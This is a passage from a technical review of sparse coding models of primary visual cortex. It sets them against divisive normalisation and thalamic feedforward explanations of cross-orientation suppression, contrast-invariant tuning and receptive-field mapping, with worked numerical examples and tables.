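V's response to the test is 0.90, and it stays at 0.90 at every mask strength. The mask activates H, but H does not overlap with V and so cannot inhibit it. The result changes when the dictionary also contains an element that overlaps both gratings:

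P = (1, 1)/√2

| Mask strength | Response of V without P | Response of V with P | Response of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.31 |

All these values satisfy the optimality conditions. With a mask of strength 1, P alone reconstructs the plaid with a total activity of 1.31, while V and H together would need 1.80. Adding the mask silences V by activating P, which is silent when either grating appears alone.

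While V and P are both active and H is silent, V's response is

a_V = test − mask − 0.06

A fixed mask thus subtracts a fixed amount, which is a larger share of the response when the test is weak. With a mask of 0.5, V keeps 49% of its response to a test of strength 1, but only 24% of its response to a test of 0.7. The contrast effect in cats goes in the same direction.

In a dictionary learned from natural images, elements at intermediate orientations could have the same effect as P, since they overlap somewhat with both gratings. Small, unoriented elements could too. Five of the 72 units that Zhu and Rozell studied had small receptive fields of a single sign and very little orientation tuning. Neither kind of element fits a plaid as exactly as P does, so suppression should be weaker than in the example.

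Recordings from cat V1 also rule out the complete takeover in the table's last row. According to *Functional implications of orientation maps in primary visual cortex*, Busse and colleagues found that the population response to a plaid resembles the sum of the responses to its two gratings when their contrasts are similar. When one grating has a much higher contrast, it dominates the response. In the example, two equal gratings instead silence both V and H.

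### The model's suppression is too weak

Zhu and Rozell plot one unit that responds less to a test grating when they add an orthogonal mask grating. Its response depends on the mask's orientation in the same way as a cat simple cell's. The mask also suppresses most of their other units, and does so more strongly when the test grating has low contrast.

They summarise the population with the ratio "between the test and plaid responses". The wording doesn't specify which response is divided by which, but the cat values show that it is the plaid response divided by the test response, so a lower ratio means more suppression. Read this way, the cat ratios of 0.11 and 0.71 correspond to reductions of 89% and 29%, exactly the figures that Priebe and Ferster give for firing rates.

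| Mean ratio of plaid to test response | Low test contrast | High test contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Cat V1 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Sparse coding model | 0.59 | 0.95 |

Zhu and Rozell call the discrepancy between the model and cats small, which understates it. At low test contrast, the mask removes 41% of the model's response, less than half the reduction in cats. At high contrast, it removes 5%, about a sixth of the reduction in cats.

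They suggest that the gap might come from the model's lack of contrast saturation. As with the preferred size of a grating, compressing each unit's final output would not help. Here it would widen the gap, because it would bring the plaid response closer to the test response. Saturation in the input could increase the suppression, but part of the effect would then come from the input rather than sparse inference.

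Unfinished inference is another possible cause. In the example, "V and H" and "P alone" can reconstruct an equal plaid equally well, so only the difference in total activity moves the network from one to the other, which makes the competition very slow. Starting from rest, V takes about 30 time constants to fall silent, or 360 ms with the full model's 12 ms time constant. After 2.5 time constants, the length of one frame in the grating simulations, V's response to the plaid is still 58% of its response to the test at the same moment. This figure is only an illustration, because the full model has a larger λ and continues from its previous state at each frame.

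The gratings' movement may weaken the suppression further. As the mask drifts, its light and dark bars change places, so for half of each cycle the image is closer to (1, −1) than to (1, 1). P does not fit (1, −1) at all. The dictionary would need another element, (1, −1)/√2, to suppress V throughout the cycle.

Longer inference should therefore strengthen cross-orientation suppression, but surround suppression becomes too strong when the network settles. The settings that make surround suppression about right leave cross-orientation suppression far too weak. This is a problem for the claim that a single sparse coding network accounts for both effects.

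### Models that divide

In the sparse coding network, active units subtract from one another's internal states. Several rival models use division, which produces masking more readily.

The best known is Heeger's divisive normalisation. Lian and Burkitt (2025), in *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization*, give a common form of it:

rᵢ = γ Lᵢⁿ / (ρⁿ + Σₖ Lₖⁿ)

Here Lᵢ is neuron i's weighted sum of the image, γ sets the maximum response, ρ sets the contrast at which the response begins to level off, and n is an exponent. The sum in the denominator runs over a pool of neurons with many preferred orientations. An orthogonal mask adds nothing to the neuron's own Lᵢ but excites other neurons in the pool, so the denominator grows and the response falls.

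Suppose that n = 2, γ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, and that the pool's total is the sum of the squared contrasts of the two gratings. A mask with a contrast of 0.5 then reduces the response to an equally strong test from 0.96 to 0.49, and the response to a test with a contrast of 0.1 from 0.50 to 0.04. The suppression does not require an element that matches the plaid, because every active neuron in the pool contributes to it.

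The same denominator produces contrast saturation. As the contrast of a single grating rises, the numerator and denominator grow together and the response levels off. In V1, responses to different orientations level off at the same contrast even though they reach different firing rates. A shared denominator explains this easily, whereas a limit on each neuron's own firing rate does not.

Normalisation also has a functional justification. Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli showed in 2001 that dividing a filter's output by the activity of related filters can remove statistical dependencies between them. Nearby filters tend to be strongly active in the same parts of a natural image, even when their outputs are uncorrelated. Zhu and Rozell object that this model is not known to reproduce the diversity of V1 responses, or to explain receptive field shapes without an added sparsity constraint.

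A model with simple normalisation nevertheless predicts V1 responses to mixed orientations well. In *Origin and Function of Tuning Diversity in Macaque Visual Cortex*, Goris, Simoncelli and Movshon (2015) measured neurons' responses to mixtures of drifting gratings with up to 55° of spread in orientation. Their model combined an oriented filter, an untuned channel, an untuned normalisation signal and a nonlinear output, with no competition between particular features. The median correlation between its predictions and the V1 responses was 0.93.

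Other evidence points to more specific suppression. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that the images that activate macaque V1 neurons least contain particular combinations of orientation, spatial frequency, phase and size. Competition between overlapping elements could make some features much more suppressive than others, whereas an untuned pool would not. However, these images were not masks laid over a preferred grating.

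Michael Spratling's 2010 model combines predictive coding with division. Like sparse coding, it reconstructs the image from the responses of its units, but its error signal is a quotient instead of a difference:

eⱼ = sⱼ / (ε + ŝⱼ)

Here sⱼ is input j, ŝⱼ is its reconstruction and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An error near 1 means the units reconstruct the input accurately. Each unit repeatedly multiplies its response by a weighted average of the errors at its inputs, so the response grows when that average is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. A mask suppresses a unit when the mask activates other units that share the unit's inputs and reconstruct them.

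Sparse activity is not the model's stated goal, but its responses are highly sparse. Zhu and Rozell acknowledge that this model reproduces most of the effects in their study, but claim that their own model has the advantage of starting from sparsity alone and also reproducing much of the variation between neurons.

Timm Lochmann, Udo Ernst and Sophie Denève published a related model in 2012, with spiking neurons and inhibition that divides individual inputs. This division happens before the neuron combines its inputs, whereas in standard normalisation it happens after. For example, if a neuron has weights of 0.5 on two inputs, and other neurons account for only the second input, halving its effect, the effective weights become 0.5 and 0.25. Standard normalisation would scale both weights by the same factor, so the receptive field would keep its shape. Zhu and Rozell point out that Lochmann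 and colleagues tested their model with idealised one-dimensional stimuli, which leaves its behaviour with real images uncertain.

*Sensory noise predicts divisive reshaping of receptive fields* explains why inference might involve division. The squared error in sparse coding suits noise that is the same size at every signal strength. If the noise grows with the signal, as it does in sensory neurons, the best inference divides the inputs before the neuron combines them. Subtraction and division can thus both be forms of explaining away, under different assumptions about noise.

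Lian and Burkitt bring the theories closer together by changing the penalty on activity. They use a network with two layers, in which the first computes the residual and the second computes the responses. With a linear prediction and elements of fixed length, this network carries out both sparse coding and the simplest form of predictive coding. At equilibrium, each active unit satisfies

Φₖ · e = H(aₖ)

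where H is the slope of the penalty. Standard sparse coding sets H to the constant λ. If H instead rises steeply with the response, high activity becomes increasingly costly and the response levels off. For example, H(a) = a²/(1 − a) gives a lone unit with drive b the response b/(1 + b), which never exceeds 1. After training on natural images, their network learns simple cells with contrast saturation.

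The new penalty makes responses level off, but it does not necessarily produce masking. It depends only on a unit's own response, so it creates no interaction between V and H, and masking would still require overlapping elements. By itself, the penalty would also make responses level off at a particular firing rate rather than at a particular contrast, although competition in a large network might change that.

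### Suppression before the cortex

Masking might not involve cortical competition. The thalamic relay cells that drive a simple cell have receptive fields in a row along its preferred orientation. The test grating drives all these relay cells together, but the mask drives them at different times, so their contributions cancel.

If relay cells responded linearly, adding the mask would make no difference. A relay cell's response would rise where the bright bars of the two gratings coincide and drop by the same amount where a bright bar falls on a dark one. Priebe and Ferster show that these changes do not cancel in real relay cells because the cells saturate at high contrast and their firing rates cannot fall below zero.

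Two relay cells are enough to show the effect of saturation. Suppose that each responds to a local contrast c with c/(c + 1), and that the mask has a contrast of 1. It adds to the test at one cell and opposes it at the other:

| Contrast of test | Linear input, test alone | Linear input, plaid | Saturating input, test alone | Saturating input, plaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
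| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

With the stronger test, the contrast doubles at one relay cell, but its response is already saturating, so it rises only from 0.50 to 0.67. The other cell receives no contrast and stops contributing, and the resulting suppression is 33%. With the weaker test, the mask dominates at both cells and their responses largely cancel, so the suppression is 68%. Neither case involves inhibition between cortical cells.

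Priebe and Ferster compared a fuller version of this model with recordings of membrane potential, the voltage across a neuron's membrane. They measured how far the mask reduced the part of the signal that rises and falls with the drifting grating:

| Reduction caused by the mask | Low test contrast | High test contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward model, input to the cell | 50% | 15% |
| Cat V1, membrane potential | 52% | 9% |
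| Cat V1, firing rate | 89% | 29% |

The model matches the membrane potential well. The spike threshold accounts for the larger reduction in firing, because a modest drop in voltage can remove most of the spikes. Averaged over many trials, the firing rate is roughly proportional to a power of the rise in membrane potential, with an exponent usually between 2.5 and 5. With an exponent of 3, voltage reductions of 52% and 9% become firing reductions of 89% and 25%, close to the measured values.

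The sparse coding model's reductions of 41% and 5% are closer to those in membrane potential than to those in firing. Cubing its mean ratios would give reductions of about 79% and 14%. Adding an output stage that cubes the coefficients might therefore improve the fit, but Zhu and Rozell already interpret the coefficients as firing rates, and the added stage would also strengthen surround suppression.

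The feedforward model has a weakness too. It predicts that the mask raises the average membrane potential, but recordings do not show a large rise. Priebe and Ferster attribute the discrepancy partly to synaptic depression, a temporary weakening of synapses after heavy use, and partly to the fact that many simple cells receive less than half of their excitation from the thalamus.

Freeman and colleagues had proposed that synaptic depression between thalamus and cortex was the main cause of the suppression. In their account, the mask keeps relay cells firing, which weakens the synapses that also carry the response to the test. *Origins of Cross-Orientation Suppression in the Visual Cortex* (2006), by Li and colleagues, tested this by measuring how quickly neurons recover from suppression. The neurons recovered too fast for depression to explain the suppression, which leaves saturation, the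 lower limit on relay-cell firing and the spike threshold as the stronger candidates.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Masks that flicker or drift very fast can test whether suppression comes from cortical cells, because relay cells can follow higher frequencies than most cortical cells. Priebe and Ferster report that such masks still suppress the response strongly. Cortical cells that cannot respond to the mask should not be able to cause this suppression, so the result counts against sparse coding and against normalisation by a pool of cortical cells.

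Experimenters can also show the test to one eye and the mask to the other. Each relay cell responds to only one eye, while most V1 neurons respond to both. In the experiments that Priebe and Ferster cite, a mask in the other eye had little effect, as the feedforward account predicts. Other recordings in cats found suppression between the eyes, which relay-cell saturation cannot explain. The cortex may therefore add a smaller amount of suppression to that from the thalamus.

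Binocular rivalry also provides evidence about how strongly cortical neurons can compete. When each eye views one of two orthogonal gratings, people see the gratings alternate, but the gratings do not alternate in this way when both eyes view them superimposed as a plaid. Said and Heeger (2013), in *A Model of Binocular Rivalry and Cross-orientation Suppression*, found that models with strong competition between orientation-selective neurons wrongly predict alternation for plaids too. Sparse coding partly avoids this problem because orthogonal elements such as V and H need not inhibit each other.

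Barbera and colleagues used adaptation to weaken cortical responses to the mask. After mice viewed the mask for two minutes, the mean response of mask-preferring neurons to it fell from 0.37 to 0.01 in units of calcium signal. In test-preferring neurons that the mask had suppressed, the mean response to the plaid barely changed, from 0.09 to 0.11, compared with 0.31 for the test alone. The masking index of these neurons moved towards zero, from −0.61 to −0.37, but most of the suppression remained.

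This is strong evidence against direct inhibition by mask-preferring neurons, but weaker evidence against sparse coding, in which the competitor is a unit like P. P does not respond to the mask alone once inference is complete, so long exposure to the mask need not adapt it.

In a second experiment, Barbera and colleagues silenced the cortex with light while recording the input that V1 neurons still received from the thalamus. Masking in this input was similar to that in the total input. Silencing should have removed the influence of every cortical unit, including P. So, at least in mice, most of the masking in a neuron's input does not require cortical competition.

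Their feedforward model also explains the facilitation. Neurons with sharp orientation tuning are consistently suppressed, but in weakly tuned neurons the effect depends on how the plaid's bright and dark patches line up with the receptive field. Shifting the plaid's phase switched these neurons from suppression to facilitation, as the model predicted.

Timing also distinguishes the accounts. Smith, Bair and Movshon (2006) studied when suppression begins in macaque V1, and Priebe and Ferster cite their work as showing that suppression starts together with the response. Competition between units should take longer to build up. In the example with an equal mask, P reduces V's response by about 15% after half a time constant and by 42% after 2.5 time constants. Suppression at full strength from the first spikes would favour the feedforward account, but competition could still play a role if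 suppression deepened over tens of milliseconds.

Drug experiments have been less conclusive. Blocking the inhibitory transmitter GABA reduces cross-orientation suppression in electrical signals from the visual cortex, which seems to support cortical inhibition as the cause. But bicuculline, a common GABA blocker, also excites neurons by closing certain potassium channels. A cleaner experiment would block inhibition inside one neuron and leave the rest of the network intact, as Nelson and colleagues did in 1994 to study orientation tuning. If inhibition from competing neurons causes the suppression, the treated neuron should no longer show it.

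Intracellular recordings already make that outcome unlikely. Priebe and Ferster found that adding the mask lowers both the excitation and the inhibition that a simple cell receives, whereas in the sparse coding network, P's inhibition of V should rise. The cortex might implement the same competition by reducing excitation, but the thalamic model predicts the fall in excitation without that extra assumption.

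An experimenter could test what cortical competition adds by mapping a neuron's receptive field with faint spots while a plaid is present. Standard normalisation predicts a weaker map of the same shape. In the sparse coding example, V's local filter changes from (1, 0) to (1, −1) once P is active, so the map should gain a suppressive region that matches the mask. Input-targeted division also predicts a change of shape. Saturating relay cells could distort the map too, so the experimenter would need to repeat the measurement with the cortex silenced and see which changes disappear.

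## Contrast-invariant tuning: why orientation selectivity keeps its width

With a fixed spike threshold, a V1 neuron's orientation tuning curve should widen as contrast rises, because more orientations provide enough input to cross the threshold. This widening, called the iceberg effect, is almost absent in recordings. The sparse coding model also shows little widening, and two neighbouring dictionary elements are enough to show why. This match is only weak evidence for sparse coding, because several other mechanisms also keep the width constant, and recordings from inside cat neurons fit one of them better.

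### How constant the width is

Physiologists usually measure the width of a tuning curve as its half-width at half-height, the angle between the peak and the orientation where the response is half as large. Alitto and Usrey (2004, *Influence of Contrast on Orientation and Temporal Frequency Tuning*) recorded from ferret V1 and fitted a straight line to each neuron's half-width against contrast. Across 47 neurons, the mean slope was 0.0016° per percentage point, so a 50-point rise in contrast increased the half-width by an average of only 0.08°. The half-width averaged 16.6° in simple cells and 23.7° in complex cells.

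Individual neurons varied more than this average suggests. The mean slope had a standard error of 0.01, which implies a standard deviation across neurons of about 0.07, or 3.4° over 50 points of contrast. Some of that spread must be measurement error, but constant width is still a more accurate description of the population than of every neuron in it.

### How neighbouring elements set the width

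In this example, the dictionary has 12 elements of length 1, spaced 30° apart around a circle in a plane. An image is a vector in the same plane. Its length c is the contrast, and θ is its angle from the element of the unit under study. With λ = 0.1, we compare this unit with a linear unit that has the same element and a threshold of 0.1.

The linear unit's response is c cos θ − 0.1 wherever this is positive. Its half-width grows from about 41° at a contrast of 0.2 to 57° at a contrast of 1. Over the same range, the sparse coding unit's half-width grows only from 15.0° to 15.4°.

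To see why, let the image lie between the unit's element and its neighbour at 30°, with both units active. Their overlap is cos 30°, or 0.87, and the optimality conditions are

a₀ + a₁ cos 30° = c cos θ − λ

a₀ cos 30° + a₁ = c cos(30° − θ) − λ

where a₀ is the unit's response and a₁ is its neighbour's. Eliminating a₁ gives

a₀ = c sin(30° − θ)/sin 30° − λ/(1 + cos 30°)

The first term falls to zero when the image reaches the neighbour's element, whereas the linear unit's drive does not reach zero until 90°. The formula applies once the neighbour is active, which happens at 7.7° when the contrast is 0.2 and at 1.5° when it is 1. Closer to the peak, only this unit is active, and its response is c cos θ − λ.

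The width therefore depends on the spacing of the elements, even though the unit's own element never changes:

| Angle between neighbouring elements | Half-width at contrast 0.2 | Half-width at contrast 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90° (no overlap) | 41.4° | 56.6° |
| 60° | 29.7° | 33.4° |
| 30° | 15.0° | 15.4° |
| 15° | 7.5° | 7.6° |

The first row is identical to the linear unit, because neighbours that do not overlap do not compete.

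Closer neighbours also make the width more nearly constant. The peak response is c − λ, so the penalty λ lowers the half-height level by 0.5λ. On the side of the curve, two active units share the penalty, and each loses λ/(1 + cos 30°), or 0.54λ. These reductions are nearly equal, so the point where the curve crosses half-height hardly moves. A linear unit loses the full λ on the side of its curve, which narrows the curve considerably at low contrast.

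According to the scaling rule, raising the contrast has the same effect on the pattern of responses as lowering λ. The shape of the tuning curve therefore approaches a limit as λ/c approaches zero. For the sparse coding unit, that limit is sin(30° − θ)/sin 30°, with a half-width of 15.5°. The rule also applies to the linear unit, whose half-width approaches 60°. But at a contrast of 0.2, the sparse coding unit's half-width is already within 0.6° of its limit, while the linear unit's is almost 19° short.

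Even the sparse coding curve widens near its base. The angle at which the unit stops responding grows from 22.3° to 28.5° as contrast rises from 0.2 to 1, a change that half-width at half-height does not measure.

An angle in this plane describes how an image mixes two elements, not the orientation of a grating. An image halfway between the elements is a blend of both, which differs from a single grating at the intermediate orientation. Turning by 180° in the plane swaps light and dark, whereas rotating a grating by 180° leaves its orientation unchanged. The resemblance between 15.4° and the half-widths in ferrets is therefore a coincidence.

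### Width against contrast in the full model

Zhu and Rozell measured their model's orientation tuning with drifting gratings at contrasts from 0.1 to 0.5. They fitted a Gaussian curve to the responses at each contrast and calculated the slope of half-width against contrast, as Alitto and Usrey had done. They left out the five units with very little orientation tuning because the fits failed. This is reasonable, since a nearly flat curve has no meaningful width.

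The mean slope, rounded, was 0.032 in the model and 0.002 in the ferret data. If both slopes are in degrees per percentage point, a 50-point rise in contrast widens the model's average curve by 1.6°, which is small but 20 times the change in ferrets. The gap between the means is about three times the standard error of the ferret mean, so sampling error in the recordings probably does not explain it.

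Zhu and Rozell nevertheless found that the model's slopes cluster more tightly around zero than the ferrets' do. A few units whose tuning widens substantially, perhaps because they lack close neighbours, could raise the mean. Unfinished inference could also contribute, because a unit responds much like a thresholded linear one until competition builds up.

Zhu and Rozell suggest that a unit's tuning stays narrow because units that better describe stimuli at other orientations inhibit it more strongly as contrast rises. They think this could happen even when those units overlap only slightly with it. In the plane example, however, the inhibition comes from the nearest neighbours, and an element at 90° has no direct effect. Zhu and Rozell did not trace the inhibition in their orientation experiment, so it is unclear how much of it comes from near neighbours in the full dictionary and how much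 from units with more distant orientations.

*Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* also reports slopes near zero for most cells in a related model. Paiton and colleagues found that sparse coding units have sharper orientation tuning than linear units or units with pointwise nonlinearities, as the plane example suggests.

Contrast invariance holds less well for circular variance, a measure of selectivity that uses the whole tuning curve. It is 0 when a neuron responds to a single orientation and 1 when it responds equally to all of them. Alitto and Usrey found that circular variance fell by about 14% when contrast rose by 50 percentage points. The response to the preferred orientation grew, while firing at the least effective orientation stayed at about two spikes per second, so the curve became more selective without becoming narrower at half-height.

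In the plane example, the spread of the whole curve instead increases with contrast, because the base widens and the unit has no background firing. Adding a constant background rate to the output could reverse this trend, but sparse inference would not be the cause of the reversal.

### An explanation without competition

Finn, Priebe and Ferster (2007), in *The Emergence of Contrast-Invariant Orientation Tuning in Simple Cells*, challenged the idea that constant tuning width depends on inhibition between cortical neurons. Their work, which Finn (2007) describes in detail in *Mechanisms Underlying Response Suppression in Cat Visual Cortex*, begins with a model simple cell that receives excitation only from thalamic relay cells. The relay cells' responses in the model come from recordings of 16 real cells.

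The model cell has a more serious problem than the linear unit in the plane example. Relay cells respond equally to all orientations, and their firing rates cannot fall below zero. A high-contrast grating therefore raises the model cell's average input even when the grating is at right angles to the preferred orientation. With a fixed threshold, the model cell fires at every orientation when contrast is high enough. Zhu and Rozell's units largely avoid this problem because their drive is linear, so the light and dark bars of an orthogonal grating cancel.

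In intracellular recordings from 127 cat simple cells, the worst orientation often raised the average membrane potential, but the median rise was only 43% of the rise at the preferred orientation. The model predicted equal rises. Finn attributes the difference to excitation from other cortical cells, which respond little to the worst orientation.

To test this, the experimenters briefly silenced nearby cortex with an electrical pulse and measured how much of each cell's excitation came directly from the thalamus. In 19 cells, the thalamic share closely matched the relative size of the response to the worst orientation. For example, one cell received 44% of its excitation from the thalamus and had a response ratio of 0.45. This is good evidence for the explanation, but it assumes that the other cortical cells are already selective.

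The membrane potential also saturated early, reaching half its maximum at a median contrast of 7.6%, compared with 15.9% for relay cell firing. Lowering the contrast therefore reduced the input at the preferred orientation less than the model predicted.

The final factor is how much the response varies from one presentation to the next. At the preferred orientation, the peak membrane potential varied 51% more at low contrast than at high contrast. Suppose the threshold is 10 mV above rest, the average response is 5 mV, and the variation is normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 5 mV, the response exceeds the threshold on 16% of presentations. With a standard deviation of 3.3 mV, it does so on 7%. A low-contrast grating at the preferred orientation can therefore produce more spikes than a high-contrast grating at the worst orientation, even when both raise the average potential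 by the same amount.

In the recordings, the half-width of the membrane potential tuning curve was on average 7.3° larger at high contrast than at low contrast, but for firing rate the difference was only 0.3°. A formula that combined the average potential with its variability gave a difference of 0.78° for firing rate. These measured quantities can therefore account for nearly constant width, although the formula's parameters were fitted to the same cells, so the result does not independently confirm the explanation.

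### Whether cortical inhibition is necessary

Troyer, Krukowski and colleagues (1998) had argued earlier, in *Contrast-Invariant Orientation Tuning in Cat Visual Cortex*, that the arrangement of thalamic inputs could not fully explain contrast-invariant tuning. Models from this line of work add inhibition that grows with contrast and is equally strong at every orientation, which cancels the untuned part of the thalamic input.

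Alitto and Usrey found partial support for such inhibition in ferrets. Among neurons with a background rate above one spike per second, the least effective orientation reduced firing to about 1.5 spikes per second below background. But Finn suggests instead that a strong grating makes the membrane potential less variable, so fewer random fluctuations reach the threshold. We cannot distinguish these explanations from spike counts alone.

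The response to the worst orientation matches the thalamic input, which is evidence against strong inhibition from neurons tuned to that orientation. Such inhibition should make the response smaller than expected from the thalamic input. Finn acknowledges that untuned inhibition remains possible. *The Effects of Short-Term Synaptic Depression at Thalamocortical Synapses on Orientation Tuning* treats the cause of the reduced response as unknown and lists untuned inhibition as one possibility. It also cites evidence from Sadagopan and Ferster that much of the fall in variability comes from the thalamic input.

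Simulations have not settled what keeps tuning width constant, because different mechanisms can produce the same result. In *Sensory coding and contrast invariance emerge from the control of plastic inhibition*, a learned network had constant tuning width only when inhibition was strong, and blocking the inhibition made its tuning widen with contrast. Banitt, Martin and Segev (2007), in *A Biologically Realistic Model of Contrast Invariant Orientation Tuning*, instead obtained nearly constant width from synaptic depression in the thalamic input. But Alitto and Usrey cite earlier models in which synaptic depression neither creates constant width nor necessarily disrupts it.

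Adaptation may also help keep tuning width constant across contrasts. *Contrast Adaptation Contributes to Contrast-Invariance of Orientation Tuning of Primate V1 Cells* reports that adaptation reduced the effect of contrast on tuning width but did not remove it. The remaining effect could reflect the use of flashed rather than drifting stimuli, or a difference between species. Adaptation probably doesn't explain Finn's results, because the experimenters presented the contrasts in random order. Where adaptation does contribute, the sparse coding objective is incomplete, because it assigns the same coefficients to an image regardless of what came before.

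### Why constant width is weak evidence

The usual range of test contrasts makes constant width easier to produce than it seems. Alitto and Usrey compared low and high contrasts that averaged 21.5% and 92.9%. If the linear unit in the plane example received these contrasts directly, its half-width would grow by about 13°. If its input instead saturated as c/(c + 0.076), reaching half its maximum at 7.6% contrast as Finn measured in cats, the half-width would grow by only about 1°, even without competition.

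This calculation leaves out the untuned part of the thalamic input, so it is not a complete explanation. But it shows that we cannot tell competition from saturation using only a small slope at moderate and high contrasts. Finn notes that tuning width in cats sometimes does not stay constant at contrasts below 8%, where saturation does less to stabilize it.

If the pool's total activity is the same at every orientation, divisive normalisation divides the whole tuning curve by one number, which changes its height but keeps its width exactly constant. The model's small slope therefore doesn't favour sparse coding over normalisation either.

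Membrane potentials provide a more specific test. In the locally competitive algorithm, inhibition changes a unit's internal state before the threshold applies. With elements 30° apart, the half-width of the state falls from 22.3° to 16.9° as contrast rises from 0.2 to 1, and at the higher contrast it is close to the output's 15.4°. In cats, however, the median half-width was 32° for membrane potential and 14.5° for firing, and the membrane potential curve widened with contrast. Finn also cites a 2001 study in which Lampl and colleagues found that receptive field maps predict membrane potential tuning. The spike threshold therefore seems to cause most of the narrowing in cats.

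These recordings are moderate evidence against treating the algorithm's internal state as a membrane potential. They are weaker evidence against the sparse coding objective, because another circuit could produce the same coefficients. The plane example is also much simpler than the full model, and Zhu and Rozell compare only the full model's output tuning with recordings.

The fall in variability could have its own functional explanation. *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* models neural activity as moving among plausible interpretations of an image instead of settling on one. Higher contrast makes the image less ambiguous, so the activity varies less. The model reproduces the decline in variability seen in cat membrane potentials. Standard sparse inference selects a single set of coefficients for an image, so its output doesn't vary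 unless noise is added.

Blocking inhibition inside one neuron would help to explain cross-orientation suppression. It could also test the role of competition in contrast-invariant tuning if the experimenter measured tuning at several contrasts, starting well below 8%. If synaptic inhibition carries out the competition, the neuron should behave like the thresholded linear unit, with broader tuning that widens as contrast rises. If saturation, variability and the spike threshold are enough to explain the invariance, tuning width should stay nearly constant over the same range of contrasts as before the block.

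## Why the measured receptive field and the dictionary element come apart

In the sparse coding model, a unit's dictionary element stays the same whether the stimulus is a spot, a long bar or a plaid, but the set of competing units changes. A physiologist cannot observe the element and has to infer a receptive field from responses. The usual methods all recover the same weights for a linear-nonlinear unit, but they can produce different estimates for a sparse coding unit because each method's stimuli activate different competitors.

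### Five measurements of the same unit

An experimenter can map a unit with spots, measure its tuning curve, or average noise images weighted by the responses they evoked. The most exciting image is the one that evokes the largest response among images of equal vector length, which keeps overall contrast fixed. The local gradient is how much the response to a particular image changes as each pixel is brightened slightly. In the sparse coding model, this gradient is the local filter of the active units.

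Testing a linear-nonlinear unit with spots recovers its weights one at a time, except any too weak to push the unit past its threshold. The image that excites the unit most is a scaled copy of the weights, and so is the gradient wherever the unit responds. The noise average is also proportional to the weights if the noise is Gaussian and white (the pixels vary independently and by the same amount). The tuning curve follows from the weights and the fixed function.

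The dictionary with one short element T and one long element L shows how these measurements separate. The table gives the results for λ = 0.1, with every pattern scaled to length 1:

| Measurement | T | Angle from T | L | Angle from L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary element | (0, 1, 0) | 0° | (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | 0° |
| Map from single bright pixels | (0, 1, 0) | 0° | (0.71, 0, 0.71) | 35° |
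| Average of strong white noise | (−0.18, 0.97, −0.18) | 15° | (0.66, 0.35, 0.66) | 15° |
| Most exciting image | (0, 1, 0) | 0° | (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | 0° |
| Local gradient, both units active | (−0.41, 0.82, −0.41) | 35° | (0.71, 0, 0.71) | 35° |

Mapping with single pixels recovers T exactly but leaves a gap in the middle of L's map, because when the centre pixel is bright, T represents it and L does not respond.

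### Why spots usually come close

Spots limit competition between units. A spot does not drive units whose elements are zero there, so many of the neighbours that would suppress the response to a long bar stay inactive. It drives the remaining units only weakly, because each element spreads its strength over many pixels, and few of these units reach the threshold. This is probably why Olshausen and Field's single-pixel maps closely resembled the elements of their trained units.

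The hole in L's map appears because the dictionary contains an element exactly the size of the spot. Most elements learned from natural scenes are much larger than a pixel, so few units match a spot this well. The small, unoriented units that Zhu and Rozell found are exceptions and could weaken parts of the maps of larger units nearby.

Noise activates competitors all over the image at once. With Gaussian white noise, a unit's response-weighted average is proportional to the average gradient of its response with respect to the image, where the gradient is zero whenever the unit is silent. If the noise is so strong that λ hardly matters, L is active in 38% of the images that make T respond. T's gradient has negative flanks in those images and equals its dictionary element in the rest. The average therefore has faint negative flanks that the spot map lacks.

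Recordings also show that the map depends on the stimulus. *Spatial Receptive Field of Color-Responsive Neurons in Macaque V1* (Yeh, 2017) mapped 206 units with both gratings and sparse noise in red and green. The grating maps were significantly more elongated and had more ON and OFF regions. Competition could produce the additional regions, as it does for T, but so could a threshold. If gratings drive a neuron more strongly than isolated spots do, they may reveal weak regions where a spot alone would not push the neuron past its threshold.

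### The most exciting image

The most exciting image matches the element in both columns of the table. For any dictionary, no image close to a unit's element and of the same length can evoke a larger response from that unit. Suppose the image is a copy of unit k's element, Φₖ, with length c, where c is greater than λ. The unit responds with c − λ and leaves a residual of λΦₖ. Every other unit's correlation with that residual is λ times its overlap with Φₖ, which is less than λ, so the other units stay silent. They also stay silent when the image changes slightly, so near its own element the unit behaves like a linear-nonlinear one with Φₖ as its filter.

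A unit might still respond more to a very different image than to its own dictionary element. This cannot happen if every overlap is zero or positive, because competitors can only subtract from the drive, and the drive is largest for the element itself. But units with a negative overlap excite each other. When the dictionary also contains copies of T and L with light and dark swapped, as Zhu and Rozell's does, T's response is 0.99 to (−0.41, 0.82, −0.41) and 0.90 to its own element. The dark copy of L responds to the dark flanks, but its element also darkens the centre of the reconstruction, so T has to respond more strongly to restore the brightness there.

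The most exciting image is 35° from T's element. A spot map shows part of this difference. When the copies are included, a dark spot on either flank evokes a response of 0.26 from T, so the map gains OFF flanks. The map then differs from the element by 22° and from the most exciting image by 13°.

In their 2017 workshop talk *Gabor limits and hyper-selectivity in the tuning of V1 neurons*, Field and Vilankar reported a larger mismatch in simulations of sparse coding. When the dictionary was four times overcomplete, receptive fields measured with spots or gratings typically differed from the optimal stimulus by 40°. Two images of length 1 at that angle have an inner product of 0.77, so they can still look alike. Field and Vilankar compared the measured field with the optimal stimulus, so the 40° difference does not show how far either one is from the dictionary element.

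The same comparison is possible in V1. Experiments like those of Fu and colleagues already use a trained network to generate an image that should excite each neuron most. An experimenter could also map the same neurons with spots, then show each neuron its spot map and its generated image at equal contrast. For a linear-nonlinear neuron, the two should match, apart from noise and weak regions that the threshold hides. If the generated image were clearly different and consistently evoked a stronger response, that would indicate a nonlinearity beyond the threshold, although competition is only one possible source.

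### Iso-response contours

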